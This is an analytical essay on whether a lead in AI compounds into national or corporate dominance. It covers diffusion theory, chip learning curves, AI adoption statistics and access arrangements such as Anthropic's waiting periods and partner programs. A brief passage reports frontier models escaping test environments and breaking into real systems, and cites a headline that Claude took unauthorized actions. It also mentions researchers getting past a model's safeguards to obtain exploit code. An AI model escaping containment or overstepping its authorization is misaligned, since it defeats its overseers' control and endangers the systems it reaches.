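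The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that using a technology widely matters more for national power than inventing it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* contrasts this with the "leading sectors" theory, in which a country rises by pioneering new technologies and dominating a few important industries. Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which improve work in many industries. According to Wellisz's summary in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), long-run growth comes from adopting these technologies across the economy, and this determines which nations rise.

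One of Ding's cases is Japan, whose firms led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s. Many people expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues this was because American businesses of all kinds used computers more widely, helped by universities that trained more people to work with them. In an earlier case, Germany excelled in the new chemical industry of the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries.

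Daniel Drezner calls Ding's theory "an apolitical theory of great-power transitions" in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Politics played a part in Japan's case. In 1986, the United States pressed Japan into an agreement to limit its chip output. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimates that for two generations of memory chips, the agreement had about the same effect as a 25 percent rise in Japanese producers' costs. Japan's property and stock markets also crashed around 1990. With only a few such contests in modern history, it is hard to tell how much of the outcome came from the spread of computers.

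The long-run data on intensity of use are consistent with Ding's view that adoption matters for growth, and they cover far more countries than his work does. They are weaker evidence about power, which also depends on population, alliances and military spending. Ding also applies his argument to AI, and in an interview with The Wire China he explains why he thinks the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

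### Learning by doing in memory chips

None of these technologies did much to help its leader keep pulling ahead. Memory chips might have, because firms learn to make them more cheaply as they produce more. As much as 90 percent of a new chip's early output can be defective, but with experience that share can fall below 10 percent. As in the deployment–learning loop, a firm that sells more chips learns faster, can charge less, and so sells still more.

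Irwin and Klenow followed 32 firms through seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992, using quarterly shipments. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each firm's costs from the market price and its market share, assuming that firms with larger shares had lower costs. They then estimated how costs fell with experience. With their average results rounded, a firm's cost $c_i$ follows

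$$c_i \propto E_i^{-0.32},\qquad E_i = Q_i + 0.3\,(Q_W-Q_i),$$

where $Q_i$ is the number of chips the firm has made so far and $Q_W$ is the number the whole world has made. Each doubling of experience, $E_i$, cuts costs by about 20 percent. A chip made by a rival adds about 0.3 times as much experience as one of the firm's own, and it makes no clear difference whether the rival is in the same country.

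Suppose firms worldwide have made 100 million chips, of which the leader made 40 million and a follower made 10 million. If firms learned only from their own production, the leader's costs would be 36 percent lower than the follower's. With the estimated spillover from other firms, the leader has 58 million chips' worth of experience and the follower has 37 million, so the leader's costs are only about 13 percent lower.

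The spillover also limits how far a lead can grow. Even if one firm had made every chip in the world, a newcomer would start with 30 percent of that firm's experience and have costs about 47 percent higher. That could easily keep the newcomer out of a competitive market, but the cost gap would not keep growing, whereas without any spillover it could grow without limit.

Most of the advantage also disappeared with the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found clear evidence in only two of seven cases that experience with one generation lowered costs in the next. Between the 16K and 64K chips, where they found no such benefit, seven firms entered the market and five left. A firm that dominated one generation therefore had only a few years to profit before it had to learn much of the process again.

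Other kinds of chip may behave differently. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, chips that keep their data when the power is off. Firms again learned mostly from their own production, and spillovers crossed borders, but learning carried over between generations much more often, so a lead in one generation could help a firm in the next.

Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how knowledge passed between firms. Engineers changing jobs, joint ventures and deals between companies could all have contributed. The deals matter because a firm can refuse them. Goldberg and Juhász also find large spillovers across borders in modern chipmaking, but they attribute them to deliberate choices. They note that firms may instead restrict access to frontier technology and exclude certain countries. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* adds that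 learning comes from deliberate efforts to improve production rather than from volume alone, and that some knowledge is lost when a process moves out of the plant where engineers developed it.

### When knowledge stops reaching lagging firms

Even firms in the same country and industry can start learning less from the leaders. In recent decades, American industries have become more concentrated and less dynamic, with fewer new firms challenging established ones. *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (Akcigit and Ates, 2023) uses a model to look for a common cause of these changes. Their earlier paper for the Jackson Hole conference (Akcigit and Ates, 2020) concludes that the main cause may be a decline in knowledge diffusion, meaning that lagging firms learn less from the best ones.

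In the model, firms within an industry compete to have the better technology. When they are close, both have good reason to innovate, because a small improvement can win the market. When one is far ahead, both put less effort into innovating, because the laggard is unlikely to win soon and the leader faces little threat. Slower diffusion leaves more industries with one firm far ahead.

Suppose that each year one firm pulls far ahead in 10 percent of the industries where firms are close, and knowledge diffusion closes the gap in 10 percent of those where they are far apart. In the long run, half of all industries will have one firm far ahead. If the rate of catching up falls to 5 percent and nothing else changes, that share rises to two-thirds.

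According to the Becker Friedman Institute, Akcigit and Ates compared four explanations: corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of entering a market, and knowledge diffusion. The comparison is useful because any of the four might explain one trend, such as rising concentration, but a good explanation has to fit several at once. They inferred the decline in diffusion from its effects, so a cause missing from the list could produce some of the same trends.

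Barro and Sala-i-Martin worried that easy copying leaves inventors with too little reward. Akcigit and Ates find that hard copying can also weaken innovation, because a leader whose position is safe has less reason to innovate. Both can be true at different levels of protection against copying. For AI, the second effect would naturally slow the growth of a large lead, provided that the leader does reduce its effort.

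### What changes when the technology does research

The difference between when a technology arrives and how widely it is used probably applies to AI too. Chatbots can reach any country with an internet connection almost at once, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption at over 50 percent in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore and under 10 percent in many lower-income economies.

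AI may be easier to absorb than cotton spinning was. Countries and firms that took up spinning later in the nineteenth century could buy manuals but often couldn't use them. An AI model can translate a technical manual in minutes and answer questions about it. An open-weight model also contains much of the skill needed to do a task, whereas a spinning machine still needed a skilled operator. But there is less public knowledge about how to build the best models than there was about how to build a mill. Many countries and firms can use these models today but can't get the full instructions for making them.

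As with capability, a fixed lag leaves a bigger income gap when growth is faster. If income at the frontier grew 20 percent a year, a technology delay of about four years would make the leader about 2.4 times as rich as the follower, which is roughly the gap that a 42-year delay produced at 2 percent growth.

The biggest difference from earlier technologies is that a leading AI model can help build the model that replaces it, which a cotton mill couldn't do. Memory-chip makers often lost their advantage when a new generation arrived, but an AI leader may keep more of its advantage. A leader that keeps its best model private also gives rivals less to learn from. In the chip equation, a newcomer's costs could be about 1.5 times the leader's if a rival's production adds 0.3 times as much experience as a firm's own, and 2.6 times if it adds only 0.05 times as much. Nobody has measured the equivalent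 fraction for AI research.

A leader with AI researchers might keep innovating even without a close rival. In Akcigit and Ates's model, a leader far ahead of its rivals cuts back because innovation is expensive and adds little to its profit. If AI makes research much cheaper, continuing could be worthwhile. The leader might also want better AI for reasons other than profit, such as military power.

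Ding's argument applies best if AI progress remains gradual. The countries in his cases had decades to train engineers and adopt new methods. A country that used electricity well suffered little lasting harm if others invented better generators first, because generators played no part in designing better ones. Wide use of AI would still make a country richer and could help fund the country's own research. But if the best models improve mainly through the work of earlier models that their owners keep private, a country that only uses AI well will depend on what those owners choose to sell.

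## Who uses AI and gains from it so far

Countries without leading AI developers would benefit mainly by using AI widely, but widespread use doesn't guarantee much benefit. Use is easier to measure than benefit. A company can estimate from its records how many people used its chatbot last month, but measuring what they gained requires knowing what they would have achieved without it. Most data on countries therefore cover use, and the better evidence on gains comes from firms and workers.

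### Countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft starts with anonymized data from its own products and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. Its worldwide estimate for the second quarter was 18.8 percent, as reported by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The table compares the Global North (richer, industrialized countries) with the Global South.

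| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North's share divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but use grew by about a quarter in both, so the ratio between them has barely changed. If the South keeps adding about 3 points a year, it will reach the North's early 2025 level in 2028, roughly three years later.

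Internet access and basic digital skills account for much of the difference in AI use between the North and the South. About 90 percent of people in the North have internet access, compared with 66 percent in the South. Among people with access, roughly 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South use AI, which reduces the ratio of North to South use from 1.79 to 1.3. Dividing AI use by the share of people with basic digital skills reduces the ratio to about 1.2. The remaining difference could come from income, language or the kinds of work people do.

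The countries that use AI most are not the ones that develop it. RYT9 ranks the United Arab Emirates first at 73.3 percent and Singapore second at 64.3 percent. (凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1 percent for the Emirates, but that was also Microsoft's figure for the previous quarter.) The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is 21st at 33.0 percent.

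Better models can also help countries catch up in use. AI use in South Korea rose from 30.7 percent in the second half of 2025 to 40.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Twelve of the fifteen economies where use grew fastest between June 2025 and early 2026 were in Asia, including Laos, Cambodia and Kyrgyzstan. Microsoft links the rise in Asia partly to models improving in local languages, and says that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. Use could grow in South Korea and Laos without a domestic developer, as long as a foreign one made its models work well in the local language.

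Anthropic's AI Usage Index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives scores of 7 for Israel, 4.6 for Singapore and 4.1 for Australia, compared with 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, based on conversations in August 2025. Australia came first in the June 2026 edition, with a score above 6, according to *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026).

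Richer countries tend to use Claude more per person. In the 2025 data, Anthropic found that 1 percent more GDP per person went with 0.7 percent more use per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person. But income is only a rough guide. Microsoft's ranking puts Spain and New Zealand well above the United States, which is richer than either.

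The gaps in Claude use between countries have not narrowed. Anthropic (2026) found no sign that poorer or richer countries gained ground between August and November 2025. In February 2026, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 percent in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The gap did narrow among American states, where the top five states' share fell from 30 to 24 percent.

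Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic has data on the whole market. Microsoft has to infer what people do on devices that don't run its software. It also counts a person who asks one question the same as a person who works with AI all day. Anthropic counts only conversations with Claude, and its country data leave out businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Claude is especially popular with programmers, which may be why Israel came first in Anthropic's 2025 index but 13th in Microsoft's ranking for early 2026.

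The same amount of use may also bring different gains. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that countries differ sharply in how well they turn access into productivity, depending on their skills, management, institutions, electricity and connectivity. Anthropic's January report found that the education level of Claude's answers closely follows that of users' questions, so better-educated countries might benefit more from the same use. However, an answer written at a higher education level isn't necessarily worth more, since a farmer could gain a great deal from a simple answer about a diseased crop.

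### Firms

Most firms now use AI, but few report much effect on their results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of executives mentioned earlier, which covered the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI, and younger and more productive firms used it more. The executives used it for an average of only about an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten saw no effect on productivity or employment over three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

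These answers don't rule out real gains. Suppose AI speeds up some tasks by 15 percent, and those tasks take up a tenth of a firm's working hours. The firm then saves about 1.3 percent of its hours, which an executive could easily miss among ordinary changes in sales and staffing. The three-year period also includes a long stretch before AI agents could do much useful work.

A large effect should appear first in software. Microsoft counted 83,000 code submissions associated with AI agents on its GitHub platform in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, developers uploaded code changes 78 percent more often than a year earlier. These figures measure activity, which doesn't always lead to more useful software. The number of software developers employed in the United States rose 8.5 percent in 2025, to a record of about 2.2 million. Microsoft, which sells AI coding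 tools, suggests that cheaper software may have increased demand for it, but says it is too early to know the full effect on jobs.

Some evidence suggests that larger firms gain more from AI. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, studied more than 12,000 European firms. Productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, so simply comparing firms with and without it would be misleading. The researchers instead used adoption by similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI for reasons unrelated to their own performance. They estimated that adoption raised labor productivity by about 4 percent on average, with no sign of job losses. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, and were bigger where firms also invested in training, software and data.

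The method works only if whatever leads the American firms to adopt AI doesn't affect their European counterparts' productivity in other ways. This result and the survey, in which most executives saw no effect, can both be right, because the two studies measure different things and an average gain of 4 percent can come from large gains at a minority of firms.

Fixed costs could explain larger firms' advantage. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses of AI depend on giving the model the right background information, which may require a firm to modernize its data and reorganize its work. Suppose this costs $1 million and saves 1 percent of payroll every year. A firm with a $500 million payroll recovers the cost in about ten weeks, while a firm with a $5 million payroll needs 20 years. The gap would shrink if software companies did the work once and sold the result to thousands of small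 firms.

Large firms' gains from AI could strengthen them against smaller rivals. But the survey found that younger firms use AI more, and a new firm can organize its work around AI from the start. Firms that become more productive also may not keep the extra money, since competition may force them to pass it on to customers.

### Workers doing the same job

The best-known early result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies during chats. The tool used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On average, agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour than those still waiting for it.

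Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30 percent. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The tool had learned from past conversations which replies tended to work, so it could pass the best agents' methods on to newcomers. Agents with two months of experience who had the tool did as well as agents with six months of experience who didn't.

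Suppose an expert resolves three problems an hour and a beginner two. If AI helps the beginner resolve 30 percent more and doesn't help the expert, the expert's lead falls from 50 to 15 percent. This spreads know-how within a firm, and the best workers, who supplied it, gained the least.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with GPT-4, a stronger model. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had scored below average improved the quality of their work by 43 percent, while those above average improved by 17 percent. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's ability, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

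In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, developers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thought the speedup was probably larger than measured, because some developers had refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The second experiment also predates the best models of late 2026.

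Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found the opposite of the customer support result in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. For five months, 640 small-business owners in Kenya received either a standard business guide or access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. The adviser had no effect on average, but it improved performance by about 15 percent for businesses that were already doing well and lowered it by about 8 percent for those doing poorly.

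The AI left more to the business owners than to the support agents. An agent got a suggested reply to a specific question and could judge it at once. The tool also drew on successful replies to similar questions from the same company's customers. A business owner had to decide what to ask, judge whether general advice suited the business, and find the money to follow it. The results of a bad decision might take weeks to appear. The weaker owners also asked for help with harder problems, which may explain part of the difference.

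This suggests that AI narrows gaps when it supplies the skill that weaker workers lack, and widens them when those workers still need their own skill to benefit from it. The stronger model alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-4 narrowed the gap among consultants and widened it among Kenyan businesses. Future models might help weaker business owners more by asking about their circumstances and warning them against risky plans. But if models can do whole projects, people who are good at choosing projects or can pay for many agents may gain most.

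Workers can become more productive without earning more. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, combined Danish surveys with administrative records for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average. Their earnings and recorded hours did not measurably change, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

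Beginners may improve the most with AI and still find fewer jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. It is uncertain how much of the decline AI caused, but an experiment on people who already have jobs can't measure any effect on hiring.

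In a survey linked to Claude use, Anthropic (2026) found that the people who delegated most to Claude expected it to take over more of their tasks within a year and were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. These expectations don't settle who gains from AI. These workers may be right, or people with secure jobs may be more willing to delegate.

### What these data can show about compounding

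Usage data can show whether the heaviest users are pulling away. In its January report, Anthropic tested this for American states with a simple model in which $U_t$ is a state's usage score at quarter $t$, measured relative to an average of 1:

$$U_t = U_{t-1}^{\,\beta}.$$

Scores move toward the average if $\beta$ is below 1, and leading states pull further ahead if it is above 1, which is what compounding would look like. Anthropic estimated $\beta$ at about 0.77. At that value, a state that used Claude twice as much as average would fall to about 1.3 times the average a year later. A value of about 0.99 is more typical of the important technologies of the twentieth century, and the same state would then need 17 years to fall to 1.4 times the average.

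The estimate probably exaggerates the speed of convergence. If random variation made a small state's score too high in August, the score would tend to fall in November even if nothing had changed, which looks the same as convergence. Anthropic first estimated that states would reach equal use in two to five years, then revised this to five to nine years with the February data.

The top 20 countries' rising share of Claude use might be an early sign of compounding, but it is a small change over six months in one company's data. Microsoft's figures for the 25 leading economies don't show the same pattern. From late 2025 to early 2026, the share of people using AI grew by an average of 7 percent in the top five and 10 percent in the bottom five. But that share can't exceed 100 percent, so its growth must eventually slow, even in a country whose advantage is still increasing in other ways.

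A better measure than the share of people using AI would include how much AI each person uses and how capable it is. Two countries could each have 40 percent of their people using AI, but people in one might mostly ask for recipes while people in the other run agents that write software. Anthropic's June report found that Claude uses more tokens when it produces more valuable work. Tokens per person, adjusted for model quality, might therefore reveal a growing gap that a count of users would miss.

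Individual users might also build up an advantage through practice. Anthropic's March report compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, and the gap was still about 4 points after accounting for task, model, country and type of use. This fits learning by doing, but more capable people may have signed up earlier, and people who found Claude unhelpful may have left. The success ratings also came from Claude.

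Even if practice explains the difference, later users could catch up. Suppose practice adds 4 points to everyone's success rate in the first six months and nothing afterwards. Someone who starts a year late would be behind for at most 18 months. The advantage would compound only if experienced users kept learning faster than newcomers, or used what they earned to buy better AI than newcomers could afford.

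The European estimate of a 4 percent gain for firms compares productivity levels, so it can't distinguish a one-time improvement from the start of a widening gap. To find compounding, researchers would need to follow the same firms for years and check whether early adopters keep growing faster than similar firms that adopted later. They would also need to show that the early adopters weren't already growing faster before they had AI.

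None of this measures whether AI developers are pulling ahead. A country can use AI heavily without contributing to the next model, and a developer can keep its improved research tools to itself. Cunningham and colleagues say the most helpful data would be how fast algorithms improve inside each company, how companies split research spending among people, AI and experiments, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Comparing these figures across several developers would show whether the leader gets more help from its AI than its followers get from theirs.

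## Arrangements for access to AI and what each changes

The argument for concentration assumes, as its fourth premise, that institutions do not prevent a lead in AI from becoming a lasting concentration of income or control. The institutions most directly involved are access arrangements, the rules and organizations that determine who may use an AI system, how capable a version they may use, at what price and for what purposes.

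What a model is used for matters as much as who uses it. A laboratory that uses a model to design training methods can greatly speed up development of the next one, whereas a hospital using it to write discharge letters has little effect. A developer or a government can allow one use and forbid the other.

| Arrangement | Who can use the model for AI research | Who can use it for ordinary work | Effect on the feedback loops |
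|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The developer's staff | Helps the leader improve its own models, but brings in no sales or outside experience |
| Selected partners | The developer's staff, and partners if their terms allow it | Partners, often for one stated purpose | Adds some revenue and experience, and gives followers little to copy |
| Paid general access | Anyone who can pay, within the terms and usage limits | Anyone who can pay | Strengthens the deployment–learning and reinvestment loops, but gives followers outputs to copy |
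| Public compute or models | Researchers the program admits | People and agencies the program serves | Weakens the reinvestment loop, because research depends less on income |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware, or with a provider that runs the model for them | Speeds up copying, and costs the publisher sales and data |

### Keeping a model inside the company

If a developer uses its best model only internally, rivals can't distill it, but few developers could do this for long unless investors kept funding models that customers can't buy.

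A model kept inside the company can still be unsafe. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into real systems (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced new limits on Anthropic's models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Some of them restrict customers, which widens the gap in access between customers and Anthropic's own researchers, while others restrict the researchers, which narrows it.

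Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. By itself, this pause widens the gap between staff and customers, because staff can use models that customers can't. However, Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic also limited employees' use of one frontier model while testing continued.

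Under a new waiting period, Anthropic's researchers will not use any model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after it is trained. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

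The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate what such measures achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median estimates.

| Measure | What it postpones | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
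| 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low, and all of them are uncertain. Even so, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 6 percent of that time, because research continues in the meantime and the January run can start with better methods than a November run would have had. A wait after each model postpones them more because it slows the feedback from one model to the next in every generation.

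Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. The true delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Amodei has proposed a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The wait would not stop a developer from selling the model. If safety testing went quickly, doctors and programmers could be using the model while its developer was still waiting.

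A delay that applied only in the United States would use up part of the American lead. Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, and a two-month delay is more than a quarter of that, though Chinese developers would also have less to copy while American ones waited. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so the United States probably can't do it alone.

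Outsiders also need a way to check that a company is observing the waiting period. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier developer.

### Releasing a model to selected partners

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, received it for defensive security work. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read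 and $125 per million it wrote.

This arrangement spread some of the gains from Mythos Preview much further than the model itself. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Once the maintainers fixed these flaws, everyone who updated the software was safer, including people who couldn't use the model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own researchers could use the model for AI research.

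In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organizations with widely used software, and in most cases a major attack on that software could affect more than 100 million people. That seems a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favors large organizations. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. If 200,000 need them, the program had reached about one in a thousand.

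Access has since become wider and cheaper. In October, Anthropic opened a program through which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. Mythos 5.2, a later and more capable model, costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68 percent less than Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model is still available only to vetted security and life-science organizations.

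OpenAI has a similar program for its cybersecurity model, called Daybreak. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September, both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first.

### When the government chooses the users

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered three federal agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The test determines which models count as "covered frontier models", as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. Developers of these models may have to plan for up to 30 days of government access before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The framework is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening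 cybersecurity defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to license models or require permission to release them.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a different power, export controls, to require Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two versions of one model. Anthropic had released both on June 9, Claude Fable 5 for the public with strong safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners with fewer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30 (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)).

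The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this finding. If the finding is right, the controls denied Anthropic's customers access for 18 days and did little to stop anyone from obtaining this capability.

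The White House has also influenced access less formally. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people who say the administration chooses which organizations can use the newest models. The administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift of power from technology companies to the government.

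Even the government's own defenders had trouble getting access to Mythos. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June, technology leaders at federal agencies said they had no clear direction on how to obtain it and use it on their networks.

These events are evidence against one reading of the fourth premise, that institutions are too weak to affect a leading AI developer. A single government order took Anthropic's newest models off the market the day it took effect. But the government used this power to narrow access and moved control from a few companies to a few officials.

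Amodei accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he wants a defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

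### Selling a model widely while limiting research

With Fable 5, Anthropic sells most of a model's usefulness and holds back a small part. Classifiers detect dangerous security requests and send them to an older model instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who tricks them into allowing slightly more than intended still can't get anything dangerous. The safeguards make little difference to most other work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, scored 75.3 percent.

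Blocking AI research this way would be harder, because code for training a frontier model looks much like other code. A developer can instead cap usage, which mostly affects heavy users such as a rival running AI researchers. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week and then had to pay for extra credits.

Price has a similar effect. Suppose an AI researcher reads 20 million tokens and writes 1 million a day. At Mythos 5.2's prices, that costs $200 a day, so a team of 10,000 costs $730 million a year. Anthropic spends about 15 cents running models for each dollar of sales, so the same team would cost it about $110 million a year. Its real advantage is smaller when chips are scarce, because using them for research means giving up sales to customers.

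Even if a leader sold its best model to rivals on the day training finished, it might still pay less than they do for AI research. General access spreads ordinary use much more evenly than it spreads the ability to do frontier research.

### Whether falling prices close the "token divide"

Wheeler (2026) warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close an emerging gap in access to AI. The effective price that businesses pay for tokens fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026).

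At the lower price, any budget buys about 70 percent more tokens, but a company that spends $1 million still gets a thousand times as many as one that spends $1,000. How much this gap matters depends on whether the users compete with each other.

Frazier (2026) uses the courts as an example in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*. Landlords hire lawyers and tenants usually don't, and big law firms are now developing their own AI. If each side's chance of winning equaled its share of the tokens used, a tenant with a tenth of the tokens would have a 10 percent chance of winning, whatever tokens cost.

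Real cases probably differ somewhat, because the first bit of help is often worth the most. Frazier cites research in which having a lawyer reduced people's chance of removal in immigration proceedings by 35 percentage points. If cheap AI could provide even part of that help to people who now have none, it might do more for them than an expensive system does for their opponents. Falling prices therefore solve much of the problem for someone who needs a letter explained or a deadline checked. They help less where both sides can keep adding effort, as in large lawsuits, cyberattacks and AI research.

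Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell in 2026 while the cost of renting AI chips rose. Using other companies' models therefore became cheaper, but renting the chips to train or run one's own became more expensive. Price cuts also don't help people without an internet connection, who make up about a third of the population of the Global South.

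Frazier wants Congress to act. Vouchers or free accounts in libraries, schools and legal aid offices could give everyone a minimum level of access to AI, but widening access to AI research would require hardware.

### Public compute

Public compute programs give researchers time on machines they couldn't afford to rent. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 in which researchers apply for time on government computers and on capacity that companies donate. Britain has built Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips.

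Public compute on this scale can let universities keep studying, testing and adapting models, but it is unlikely to produce a rival to OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024. If Isambard-AI did nothing else, it could supply that many hours on similar chips in about three weeks. But hundreds of research groups share such a machine, and a developer needs much more computing power for experiments than for the final run.

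Public computing can indirectly help developers who trail the leaders if researchers use it to find more efficient training methods and publish them, although the leaders can use those methods too.

Governments can also get computing capacity from the companies they oversee. After the June export controls, Anthropic promised the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. This may help officials check developers' claims, but an agency that relies on capacity donated by a company has less leverage in a dispute with that company.

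### Chip export controls

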